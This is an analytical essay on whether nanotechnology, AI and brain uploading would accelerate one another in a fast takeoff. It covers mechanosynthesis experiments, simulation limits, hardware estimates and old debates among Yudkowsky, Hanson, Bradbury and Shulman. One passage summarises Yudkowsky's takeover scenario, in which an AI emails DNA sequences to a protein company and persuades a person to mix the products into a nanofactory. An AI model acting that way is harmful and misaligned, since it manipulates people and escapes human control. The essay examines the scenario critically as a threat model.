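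Jones says that AI could plausibly help if politics caused the delay, but that it is less clear what AI could do about a mistaken concept. This is too pessimistic in one respect, since a capable AI could abandon a bad concept and work on a better one. But an AI that switched to soft, watery machines might produce excellent medicines and still lack the extremely fast computers that other links in the bootstrapping argument require. The notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995), which its author revised in July 2026 after losing faith in the original vision, similarly predicts that powerful molecular technologies will come but will probably resemble biology more than clockwork.

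### The mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026

Physicists had moved atoms mechanically before. In 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to remove and replace single silicon atoms on a silicon surface. But experimenters rarely know the exact shape of their tip, which makes it a poor chemical tool.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the microscope's sharp tip with a silicon chip that is flat at its end, and scattered tall molecules over the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a tip and images the chip, so the experimenters can see where on the chip they want to build. They also know what their tool is, because the molecules are all of one designed type.

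Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap. A building step goes as follows:

1. The experimenters raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves a very reactive end.
2. They line up that end with a chosen spot on the chip and set the voltage to zero.
3. They bring the chip closer, pull it back and take another image.
4. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 50 trillionths of a metre deeper, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.

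Barrera and colleagues used the method to remove a single chosen hydrogen atom, succeeding in 27 of 28 trials. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then used it to add carbon, as reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a reactive site, then pressed a carbon pair into it. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They placed nine pairs (18 atoms) in an X, and also added second pairs on top of earlier ones, making chains of four carbon atoms. Success rates for the steps ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. They worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

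*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same molecule on bare silicon without a prepared site. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries (54 per cent), and in many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The sticky fingers problem is therefore real, but a chemist can reduce it by preparing the site or changing the tool. The experiments also show precise chemistry without water for a handful of reactions, which answers part of Smalley's question in Drexler's favour. They also supply some of the error rates that the National Academies said nobody could predict.

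These results count against some of Clark's reasons from 2000. Blue and colleagues found that when they removed one silicon atom, the gap kept switching between several shapes and disturbed neighbouring atoms. When they removed two from adjacent rows, the surrounding atoms rearranged themselves into a new pair. Even identical silicon atoms therefore behave differently depending on what surrounds them. The experimenters' procedure was closer to Finney's picture of working by rote and checking after every step.

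All the results come from employees of one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which wants to sell the technology and has filed patents on it. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) described the carbon work as a pre-publication study, and no independent laboratory appears to have repeated it. An advocate's article, Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, points out that Drexler never denied the need for specialised tools, error correction and automation, and that his dispute with Smalley was about whether chemistry allows positional control at all. That is fair to Drexler, but the tools, error correction and automation matter as much to a fast takeoff as positional control does.

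A great deal of progress is still needed. According to Rintamaki, the assembler arm in *Nanosystems* contains about 4 million atoms. If each step added two atoms, building an arm would take 2 million steps. At a 93 per cent success rate, even a 100-step sequence would finish without an error only about once in 1,400 attempts. At one step a minute, 2 million steps would take nearly four years without a break, whereas *Nanosystems* assumes that each device performs more than a million operations a second.

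Some errors can be corrected. Blue and colleagues accidentally knocked loose an extra silicon atom and then removed it with another tool. But each tool molecule adds its carbon only once, and then the experimenters move to a fresh one. Chemists make the molecules by ordinary synthesis, and a large microscope moves them. An assembler would have to reload its own tools and eventually build the mechanism that positions them, and nobody has yet made even a mechanosynthetic motor. Of the six steps, these experiments belong to the first synthesis.

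### Can simulation replace the experiments?

An AI could skip many rounds of laboratory work if it could predict the results. Whether it could do so became the main issue in a debate that began with Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria". In a 2022 essay, he described an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins and persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins form a crude nanofactory, which builds tiny diamond-like machines that reproduce using sunlight and air. The scenario uses the protein route to reach the diamond one and leaves almost no time for failed experiments.

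In 2023 a physicist writing as titotal examined this idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The physicist found that the relevant research field was tiny, most work on diamond was theoretical, and experimenters had not got beyond very basic manipulation. The essay concluded that the technology was a long way off. Its description of the experiments is now out of date because Cowie and colleagues have since joined carbon atoms mechanically, though on silicon rather than diamond.

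A common reply was that a dangerous AI does not need nanotechnology, because it could use robots, engineered organisms or human allies. That may be a good answer about the dangers of AI, but it does not support the claim that AI would speed up nanotechnology. Another reply was that Yudkowsky meant the scenario only as a minimum, since a superintelligence might find something better, but this cannot support a timetable unless somebody can say what the better method is.

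The more useful argument was about calculation. Quantum mechanics determines how molecules react, but solving its equations exactly takes too much computation for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory. In its standard form, computing time grows with about the cube of the system's size, so a calculation with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long. A more accurate standard method scales with the seventh power, so the same doubling makes the calculation take 128 times as long.

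An entrepreneur who was trying to build Drexler's kind of machines argued on LessWrong that these approximations fail where they matter most. He said that they ignore the weak attractions between nearby surfaces and miss how surface atoms rearrange, and that some simulated reactions for building diamond had not worked in the laboratory. Machine learning has done best where data are plentiful, but this field has few measurements that an AI could use to correct such errors.

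His opponent asked him to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and almost no experiments. The opponent gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of working out how to build nanotechnology. The entrepreneur thought they had no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back.

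His comparison is too strong, because known physics determines how the molecules react, while the scientists know nothing that determines the number of fingers. His description of density functional theory is also too harsh. Chemists routinely add corrections for weak attractions, and Cowie and colleagues used a version that has one. But he was right that a team without experiments would struggle to know which approximations to trust, so it could have a correct design among a thousand wrong ones and no way to identify it.

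The new experiments show that calculated bond strengths alone can give the wrong answer. Cowie's carbon pair stays on the chip only if its bond to the tool breaks and its bond to the silicon holds. Calculations put the tool bond at 5.200 electronvolts and the silicon bond at 5.139. On those figures alone, the silicon bond should break slightly more often, but in practice the carbon nearly always stayed on the chip. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement does give the right result, but Cowie and colleagues present it alongside the experiment as a proposed explanation, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

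Blue and colleagues had more success when the difference was large. They wanted a tool that would always remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which raised the calculated strength of the tool bond to 5.488 electronvolts. They also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in 163 of 163 attempts. A designer can therefore trust such calculations when they strongly favour one outcome, and should choose reactions of that kind. An AI could use this approach to reduce the number of experiments, but it would still need some. Even 163 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 2 per cent, which is far too high for an assembler with millions of steps.

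### What AI has sped up so far

AI has made the most difference to protein design. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, used an AI model to design proteins that stick to chosen targets. About 19 per cent of the designs they tested worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of their earlier method. At that rate, a laboratory can test dozens of designs instead of thousands, which speeds up the design step of the protein route and cuts the number of rounds in the first synthesis. It does not speed up the later steps. A protein that sticks to a target is much simpler than one that holds a reactive molecule in position and adds it to a growing structure. No design program has shown how to get from soft proteins to stiff machines.

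Machine-learned force fields speed up simulation. A force field is a formula for the forces between atoms, and a machine-learned one approximates the results of quantum calculations with a small fraction of the computing. In 2025 researchers led by Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million such calculations for training these models. The calculations used density functional theory, so even a model that matched them perfectly would have the same errors. Such a model lets an AI examine far more designs, but it does not settle a near tie like the one in Cowie's experiment, and it may go badly wrong on structures unlike those in its training data.

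Autonomous laboratories speed up some kinds of synthesis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that software and robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because the software had misidentified the products. Such errors in interpreting experiments are a serious weakness if the work is meant to proceed without people. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a commercial machine that deposits very thin layers of material at chosen places, so that researchers can test what an AI has suggested. Its maker says it can handle more than 450 materials. Neither system places individual atoms where a designer wants them.

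AI has also controlled the microscopes themselves. Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, had a program learn by trial and error how to peel single molecules off a silver surface. This is close to what mechanosynthesis needs, since a program could line up tools, recognise errors and run overnight. It could speed up the first synthesis considerably, but it would not supply new reactions or a way for an assembler to reload its tools.

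AI contributed little to the mechanosynthesis experiments, as far as the published accounts show. Blue and colleagues report using Microsoft Copilot to imitate peer reviewers' comments, and they mention machine learning as a possible way to classify their images. Developing the experimental technique seems to have been the slow part. Freitas and Merkle started a company to pursue a nanofactory in 2008, and Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), by a member of the CBN team, describes an August 2025 preprint as the group's first academic report of experiments. For years before that, the team filed patent applications instead of submitting papers. The long gap is not the minimum time needed, because few people worked on the problem, and more money or better AI might have shortened it.

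This evidence offers little support for the claim that an AI could get from a design to an assembler in days. A very capable AI with many well-equipped laboratories might do in several years what would otherwise take decades, particularly if it found a protein device that could build stiffer ones. That would be enough for a slow version of the middle claim. Brown's timetable would require nearly every reaction to work the first time, which is very unlikely given the error rates measured so far.

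### Would uploads do better?

Uploads would help with the same steps as AI but bring different skills. A copy of an experienced microscopist would already know how to prepare a clean surface and when to distrust an image. Sandberg doubted in 1999 that an AI could learn such practical knowledge from the internet, and an upload would not have to. Copying uploads would also end the shortage of nanoengineers that worried Bradbury.

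But an upload would know only what the original person knew, and nobody yet knows how to build an assembler. Extra speed would also be of limited use in the laboratory. Barrera and colleagues clean their silicon chips by heating them for five minutes at a time, which would feel like three and a half days to an upload running a thousand times faster than a person. A team of uploads would do better to run hundreds of microscopes at once, but somebody would have to build them first.

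## Would nanotechnology quickly produce AI or uploads?

Writers on takeoff have proposed that assemblers could speed up AI or uploading in three ways: by making computing cheaper, by providing better instruments, and by manufacturing both computers and instruments cheaply.

The most common argument that nanotechnology would quickly produce AI or uploads is that it would make computing cheaper. Assemblers could make enormous numbers of processors much smaller than today's. Extra computing can partly make up for a lack of understanding, as in Yudkowsky's plan for a brute-force seed AI. Similarly, an uploader who doesn't know which details of a neuron matter can simulate all of them.

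Better instruments would mainly help uploads and neuromorphic AI. A scanner has to record which neurons connect to which, and the type of each synapse (the junction where one neuron passes signals to another). Researchers may also have to record activity in a living brain, because its structure may not show how each part responds. Molecular devices small enough to sit among the neurons could in principle record that activity.

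Cheap manufacture would supply computers and instruments in bulk. BioWorld's *Full reconstruction of brain tissue block gives insights into structure function* reports that a Harvard group took ten years to reconstruct about one cubic millimetre of human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger. A nanofactory might make a million electron microscopes, more than any laboratory can buy, and they could all work at the same time. But each microscope would be no faster, and having more of them would not help researchers who don't yet know what to measure.

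### Yudkowsky's timetable

In August 1999 Yudkowsky gave numerical estimates of how fast this would happen, using two timescales. CRNS, which he had expanded in June as "Current-Rate No-Singularity time", gives the date when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its 1999 rate. NRNS starts when nanotechnology arrives. He did not expand that abbreviation in the August message, but it presumably means "nanotech-rate no-singularity".

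| Time after nanotechnology arrives (NRNS) | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-copying weapons ("military attack goo") |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Shields against ordinary grey goo |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploading |
| About 6 years | Uploading kiosks in supermarkets that leave the customer's brain intact |

The list has no entry for AI, so it covers only one of the two links that start from nanotechnology.

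Yudkowsky wrote it in reply to den Otter, a list member who wanted to upload himself before anyone built a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had dated uploading to 2040 and the kiosks to 2060, but he had also written that almost everything Drexler described would follow within a year of the first assembler. Den Otter understood him to expect that assembler in about 2015. He replied that a 25-year gap between assemblers and uploads made no sense if nanotechnology was that powerful, and that a 45-year wait for the kiosks would mean progress was slowing down. He bet that uploading could be feasible by 2020.

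Yudkowsky answered that his dates left out nanotechnology because they were CRNS dates. Four years after a 2015 assembler is 2019, a year earlier than den Otter's guess, so they no longer disagreed on this point. His answer also implies that 25 years of ordinary progress would fit into four years, which is about six times as fast as in 1999, and that 45 years would fit into six, which is seven and a half times as fast.

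The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar conversion in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, but he did not need an assembler to start the acceleration. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that a century of progress at today's rate would take 25 years, though it would take about 30 if the rate rises smoothly. Kurzweil stated the rule behind his conversion, whereas Yudkowsky did not explain why nanotechnology would make progress six times faster rather than two or fifty times.

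Yudkowsky had attributed his 2040 date to *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (Merkle, 1989), which he remembered as saying "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040", but Den Otter couldn't find those words in it. When Yudkowsky looked again, he admitted that the paper described only a detailed wiring diagram. He didn't think such a diagram could reproduce a conscious mind, or even one that could compute, though AI researchers might learn something from it. He still remembered seeing a 2040 estimate for real uploading, but he couldn't say where.

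Merkle proposed cutting a brain into slices a thousandth of a millimetre thick, imaging them with electron microscopes and having computers trace the cells. The raw images would take up about 10²² bits, so the computers would keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, recording its branches, type and connections. At 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the model would take up 10¹⁷ bits. Merkle expected this to cost less than a billion dollars within one or two decades, without any major breakthrough. He thought chemical stains might eventually show what each synapse does, but he mostly didn't address function.

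He was right about the amount of data. The Harvard group's 1.4 petabytes, scaled up to a whole brain, comes to about 1.3 × 10²² bits. But nobody had mapped a human brain by 2009, and nobody has yet. Yudkowsky's four-year estimate might still be right, but he didn't show how he derived it, and he could no longer name a source for the date he compared it with.

### Is the assembler the hard step?

Robert Bradbury made a bolder claim on 4 August, the day before that exchange. Another member had asked why going from assemblers to superintelligence should be any quicker than going from superintelligence to uploading. Bradbury replied, "The assembler is the hard step." He said that once it existed, people would go from nothing to 10²⁵ times the computing capacity of a brain in a few weeks to a few months. With that much power for simulation, he had to believe someone would work out uploading very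 quickly.

He imagined assemblers that take planets apart and turn them into computers. At about 20 watts each, 10²⁵ brains would use roughly half the Sun's output. The few months he allowed would therefore have to include rebuilding much of the solar system, which is a large task to describe as an easy step.

Even if engineers built the hardware, they would still need software. Bradbury assumed that enough hardware would yield a superintelligence, and did not explain who would write the software or how. His argument about uploads has a similar gap. A computer can simulate a brain only if someone has measured the brain and knows how its parts behave, and a bigger computer doesn't provide those measurements.

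### Hanson's expensive upload

Hanson took nearly the opposite view in July 2000. He expected that someone would make a single upload, for less than a billion dollars, well before advanced nanotechnology. Biologists had read the human genome without nanotechnology because one genome was worth the expense. One brain could be worth much more, since a company could sell the work of as many copies as customers wanted. The scan would destroy the original brain, so Hanson suggested that the first upload might be a cryonics patient, someone already legally dead and kept frozen.

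David Blenkinsop, another member, could not see how anyone would collect data on a quadrillion synapses with ordinary technology, and pictured a forest of pipettes sticking out of the patient's skull. Bradbury thought it could work if the patient did not have to survive, because very fine slicers and powerful microscopes could trace the connections in a dead brain. He called the result a "copyload" and preferred an "evoload", a gradual transfer over many years that would probably need medical nanotechnology or very advanced biotechnology. He also warned that a synapse's strength might depend on which chemicals it contained. Identifying them would take tools perhaps ten years away, and the scan would be slow and very expensive.

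Bradbury estimated that a brain map would occupy 5 terabytes and fit on one disk drive by 2007. But his inputs (60 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each and 84 bits per synapse) give about 630 terabytes. A few dozen large hard drives can hold that much today, so storing the finished map is no longer a serious obstacle.

Bradbury's main objection was cost. Before nanotechnology, he wrote, an upload would need a roomful of hardware and a great deal of electricity. It might take another 10 to 15 years before running one cost less than feeding a person, and by then AI might be doing the work. Hanson accepted that AI could come first, but thought Bradbury had "unrealistic hopes" for a sudden transition. If costs fell gradually, it would at some point become profitable to upload one person and make billions of copies. Copies of the first few dozen people could then fill most of the market before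 millions of others could afford uploading.

Hanson's argument leaves open the possibility that nanotechnology would produce uploads quickly, since uploads could arrive sooner with nanotechnology even if they don't need it. But if uploads are coming anyway, nanotechnology contributes only the years it saves, which on Hanson's view could be very few or none.

Brown doubted that uploads would arrive without nanotechnology, though he granted that it was not essential in principle. Finney recalled that Brown had once calculated that a low-level simulation of the brain's neurons would need more computing power than a world without nanotechnology could supply. Hanson expected researchers to start with very detailed simulations, learn which details mattered and drop the rest, cutting the computing power needed by many orders of magnitude. Brown agreed, but thought this learning would take several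 decades. He expected basic nanotechnology between 2010 and 2030, and brain simulation between 2030 and 2050.

Hanson replied that learning how neurons work might take some time, but that simplifying the simulation afterwards would be much quicker. He also saw nanotechnology as a gradual improvement in manufacturing, so he didn't think the details of its progress mattered much. He later added that most of what happens in a neuron has nothing to do with the computation it performs. If so, uploads could run on fairly modest hardware. But he had no list of processes to leave out, and nobody has produced one since.

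Brown then pointed out that the order of events was hard to predict. Nanotechnology might make computers cheap enough to run uploads, but AI researchers could buy the same computers. Direct connections between brains and machines, and ways of raising human intelligence, might also come before uploads. Hanson wrote that he was not sure "we know much about how nanotech changes the relative rates of progress". Bradbury, who had been confident a year earlier, now agreed. He called nanotechnology "simply the enabling technology" and said that what people got out of it would depend on where they put their money and energy.

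Nanotechnology could speed everything up even if this doubt is justified, but the doubt makes it hard to predict which technology would come next, because that depends on how difficult the remaining problems are. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, thought sentient AI was a vastly harder problem than uploading, while Yudkowsky had called uploading ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch. Neither had a way to measure the difficulty.

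### Probes inside a living brain

Eth (2017) gave a reason to think that uploading depends more on instruments than on computers in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Electron microscopes show the structure of dead tissue but not its activity. Magnetic resonance imaging can record activity in a living brain, but only coarsely, and single-cell electrodes record too few neurons. Eth concluded that uploads are unlikely without nanoscale neural probes, which could record activity inside and between cells at many places in a living brain.

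Eth argued that much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than a cell. Neurons compute in their branches as well as in their cell bodies. They use about 10 common signalling chemicals and about 200 less common ones that adjust how neurons respond. They can also affect one another through electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. Most of these findings surprised neuroscientists, and Eth expected more surprises. If he is right, Hanson's plan to throw away most of the detail would be much harder to carry out.

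Neuromorphic AI could be built with less information about the brain than an upload. Its designers need general principles, and they can write their own algorithms to do the job of any part of the brain they don't understand. An upload needs the details because it has to reproduce a particular person. Eth therefore thought that probes would help uploads more than neuromorphic AI. If neuroscience got far ahead of the probes, neuromorphic AI would have the advantage.

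The order mattered to Eth because he considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind, as messy as a brain but not necessarily with human compassion. Probes might seem to make that outcome more likely, because they would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to AI designed from scratch, which needs no brain data. Eth answered that uploads and neuromorphic AI depend on much of the same research and would probably arrive close together, while AI designed from scratch might arrive much earlier or later. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive two years before uploads but twenty years after AI designed from scratch. If probes bring uploads forward by six years and neuromorphic AI by three, uploads arrive a year before neuromorphic AI, and AI designed from scratch still arrives first.

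Sandberg and Bostrom had argued in 2008 that uploading could work without such probes. Many automated microscopes would scan a dead brain, and laboratory experiments on neurons would show how to model them. Eth was very doubtful, since cells can behave quite differently outside a living brain. That is a good reason to measure neurons in living brains, but not to measure every neuron in the person being uploaded. If neurons of the same type follow the same rules, researchers could learn the rules from samples and take everything else from the scan.

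Eth's probes may not need an assembler either. He used "nanotechnology" in the broad, modern sense, which includes carbon nanotubes and other new materials for computer chips. If ordinary laboratories can make good enough probes, those probes could bring uploads closer decades before anyone builds a nanofactory. In that case, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would not be what led to uploads.

### What faster computers actually did

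Assemblers do not exist yet, but very fast computers do, so we can check part of the computing argument against what has happened. The table lists four estimates of the computing power a brain needs, with the first supercomputer to reach each one on the Top500 list, which ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of equations. The last two estimates come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008).

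| What the estimate assumes | Operations a second | First reached |
|---|---|---|
| The whole brain is as efficient as the retina (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ | 2005, Blue Gene/L |
| Every signal at every synapse counts (Bostrom) | 10¹⁷ | 2018, Summit |
| Neurons are fairly simple units that fire or stay silent | 10¹⁸ | 2022, Frontier |
| The electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron matters | 10²² | Not yet |

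The comparison is rough, because brains don't solve equations the way supercomputers do. But supercomputers got ten times faster about every four years during this period, so a tenfold error in one of the first three estimates would move its date by only about four years. Companies built all these machines with chips from ordinary factories. A single AI chip costing tens of thousands of dollars now performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure for a brain, so by his estimate Bradbury's roomful of hardware would now fit on a desk.

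The first computer to reach Moravec's figure came years before AI systems could hold a useful conversation or write software. Besides hardware, developers needed better training methods, huge collections of text and code, and money from investors.

Computing was still a bottleneck. Modern AI systems learn from examples, and the learning takes far more computing than answering a question afterwards. A brain working at 10¹⁷ operations a second would perform about 10²⁶ operations in thirty years. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used a few times that number. More computing therefore did help produce AI, but developers got that computing without assemblers.

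The value of extra computing also depends on what AI researchers already know. In 1999 they had no proven method for turning a sudden supply of molecular computers into a capable AI. Today's developers have methods that reliably improve with more computing, so the same supply would help them much more. This is a problem for the strong claim, which is supposed to hold regardless of the state of AI research.

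Brute-force search might replace understanding on a large enough computer, but nobody has tested one. Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that repeating the evolution of nervous systems on a computer within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Bradbury's 10²⁵ brains would provide 10³⁹ to 10⁴², depending on whether Moravec or Bostrom is right about the brain's computing power, which is well inside that range. But if early nanofactories made computers a thousand times faster than the top machines on the ranking, they would still be billions of times too slow for even the lowest estimate.

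For uploads, faster computers have made much less difference, because nobody has a human brain scan to run on them. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calls a complete wiring diagram of a human brain "a more distant goal" than one of a mouse. Researchers mapped the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and an ordinary laptop could run a simple model of so few cells, but nobody has yet produced a complete emulation of the worm. Hardware may still be an obstacle if the fourth estimate is right, but the largest AI data centres come much closer to 10²² when one counts the less precise arithmetic that AI chips do best.

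The software might be an obstacle too. In July 1999 Brown claimed that even the simplest approach to uploading, a brute-force simulation of molecules, would take at least hundreds of millions of lines of extremely complex code. Eugene Leitl, another list member, denied this. Leitl's view is more plausible for that approach, because a simulator can apply the same few physical rules to every molecule. Most of the complexity would be in the data about where the molecules are.

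The best case for a fast link from nanotechnology to uploads therefore depends on instruments that can collect such data. A first assembler could not do this, so engineers would still have to design devices that work inside a living brain without disturbing it, and then test them in animals. Nanofactories could make billions of these devices cheaply, and researchers could run many experiments at once, but an experiment on how a brain keeps a memory for a year would still take a year. Yudkowsky's four years would leave time for only a few such experiments in sequence, even if the instruments worked from the beginning.

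## Do uploads and synthetic AI lead to each other?

An upload and a synthetic AI both run on computers, so neither needs an assembler to help produce the other. Work on uploads could lead to AI in two ways. Neuroscientists trying to build an upload may learn enough about the brain to help AI researchers, even if the upload never works. If it does work, its copies may become AI researchers. AI could also do much of the analysis needed to create an upload, though it could remove the main reason to fund one.

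### What partial knowledge of the brain could lead to

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used research on uploads as his main example of a technology coupling, in which work on one technology can reliably lead to another because the second is a necessary step toward the first or an application that people will find irresistible. He thought work on uploads had a good chance of producing neuromorphic AI before it produced an upload.

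Like Eth, he reasoned that neuromorphic AI requires less information about the brain than an upload does. In a 2014 article in The Conversation, he expected neuromorphic AI to come first, then a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only later a faithful copy of a particular person.

AI researchers have already borrowed ideas from the study of brains and behaviour, including the artificial neuron and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Bostrom also listed open questions whose answers might help them, such as how working memory stores structured information and whether the cortex has a standard processing unit. But he called the strength of the link between uploading and AI debatable, because people may be able to create an upload without understanding thought. Engineers could model each type of neuron and copy the wiring without knowing how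 the whole brain reasons.

A contributor to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, compared uploading to stealing advanced technology from a locked store. Better lock-picking tools bring no visible benefit until the lock opens. If the comparison is right, uploads could arrive abruptly, with no neuromorphic AI beforehand.

The evidence so far suggests that the spillover is real but small. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a program that controls a simulated fly's body and takes its structure from the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain. This is neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense, and it exists before anyone can faithfully upload even a fly, which is the order he predicted. But researchers had already used ordinary AI methods to teach simulated humans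 and four-legged animals to walk. As far as published accounts show, no leading AI system of 2026 has a design based on a connectome.

A strong coupling would support the weak claim that the two fields help each other, but it would also rule out uploads as one of the strong claim's three starting points. If work on uploads reliably produces neuromorphic AI first, uploads cannot be the technology that arrives first.

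### Uploads as AI researchers

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* compares making an upload to porting a program, or moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port software without knowing how it works, as long as they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. Hanson thought engineers might learn that much while AI remained one of the hardest design problems anyone had attempted. If uploads came first in this way, they would be ordinary people with no special insight into their own minds.

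Hanson also expected copying to push wages down, since some uploads would keep making copies as long as the copies could earn enough for a life worth living. Employers would then use more labour and less equipment, giving low-paid uploads fewer computers and other aids. Hanson did not apply this to AI research, but if he was right, cheap uploads could weaken the commercial case for developing AI that merely matches people.

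In November 2008, during a debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson returned to the subject in a blog post called "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden increase in an AI's power). He expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the winner would be little more than a year ahead of its closest rival.

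The winner would then try many shortcuts to make its upload cheaper, checking each time that it stayed sane. Hanson thought the first few orders of magnitude of cost reduction would come easily, but later ones would be hard. Uploads would soon dominate the economy, which would settle into a new and faster rate of growth. Once the easy gains were gone, better ways of expanding and reorganising minds would be very hard to find, although he allowed that such a wealthy society might find them. He assumed that no other form of machine intelligence existed, and left the alternatives for other posts.

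The researcher Carl Shulman asked Hanson when AI written by hand would appear. He told Hanson to imagine studying the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether the copies would really be unable to write a superhuman AI within a month, which would give them about 83 million years of research time in total. The uploads could also experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work, which would give them far better evidence than today's neuroscientists have.

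Shulman set out part of his reasoning as a model in a separate post the same day. It has three quantities:

- *s* is the project's knowledge, measured in years of research on the design of uploads.
- *h* is the amount of computing hardware it has, which stays fixed in the short run.
- *e* is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*.

Knowledge then grows at the rate ds/dt = h × e(s). If a project has 1,000 units of hardware and each runs one upload, it gains 1,000 researcher-years of work each year. If that research doubles the uploads' efficiency, the same hardware can run 2,000, and knowledge grows twice as fast.

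Shulman concluded that steady doubling would require a very particular relation between knowledge and efficiency, and a different one for each amount of hardware. With much less hardware, improvement would become very slow, and with ten times more it would explode. The equation doesn't quite support this, because whether the doublings speed up depends on the returns to research rather than the amount of hardware. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, so that e = ks for some constant k, knowledge doubles every 0.69/(hk) years for any amount of hardware h. With ten times the hardware, each doubling takes a tenth as long, but the doublings remain regular. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, for example with its square root, each doubling takes longer than the last on any amount of hardware.

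Shulman's practical argument is stronger. When uploads first become cheaper than human engineers, thousands of those engineers will still be making progress. Replacing them with millions of uploads should produce much more progress, even with diminishing returns. But the model only covers uploads making uploads more efficient, and getting from there to AI takes a further step.

Yudkowsky suggested a possible step. He doubted that anyone could make an upload thousands of times cheaper without understanding how it worked, and thought that anyone with that understanding could also upgrade it. Hanson replied, much as he had argued in 2000, that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than necessary. Both could be right about different stages. An engineer who knows how neurons behave can leave out irrelevant chemistry. Further savings would require replacing blocks of neurons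 with simpler programs, which was Bostrom's 1998 route to neuromorphic AI.

So uploads probably would lead to AI, though Hanson did not say how soon. His dispute with Shulman was mainly about whether the leading project could gain a dominant advantage over everyone else. Even a wait that felt long to the uploads might be short for other people, since uploads running at a thousand times normal speed would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that a later transition to AI should be less explosive than if AI had come first, because the uploads would already be numerous and fast.

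Shulman's scenario has a problem that was harder to see in 2008, when he imagined AI that researchers would at first write by hand. Successful AI systems have instead learned from huge amounts of data on huge computers. If an upload needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, the estimate for fairly simple neurons, a million uploads running at a thousand times normal speed need 10²⁷. Every couple of seconds, they would use more computing than the largest AI training runs of 2025 used in total. Even on Moravec's much lower estimate for the brain, they would use that much every few hours. Anyone with that much computing could probably make very capable AI by existing methods, without waiting for uploads to invent it.

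### How AI could help make an upload

AI already exists and uploads do not, so the link from AI to uploads now matters more than the reverse. The usual plan for making an upload has four steps, and AI has helped much more with some than with others.

| Step | What researchers have to do | How AI has helped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and take an image of each | Little, since most gains came from better microscopes |
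| Tracing | Follow every neuron from slice to slice and find its synapses | A great deal, though people still correct the mistakes |
| Inferring function | Work out how each cell and synapse responds to signals | Some good predictions in flies, but no general method |
| Running the model | Calculate the activity of all the cells together and connect them to a body | Mostly through chips and software that companies developed for AI |

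Tracing neurons used to be very slow because people did it by hand, and a single mistake can join two neurons that never touched. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the original roundworm map cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron, a 165-fold reduction. The report attributes this reduction to both AI tracing and faster electron microscopes.

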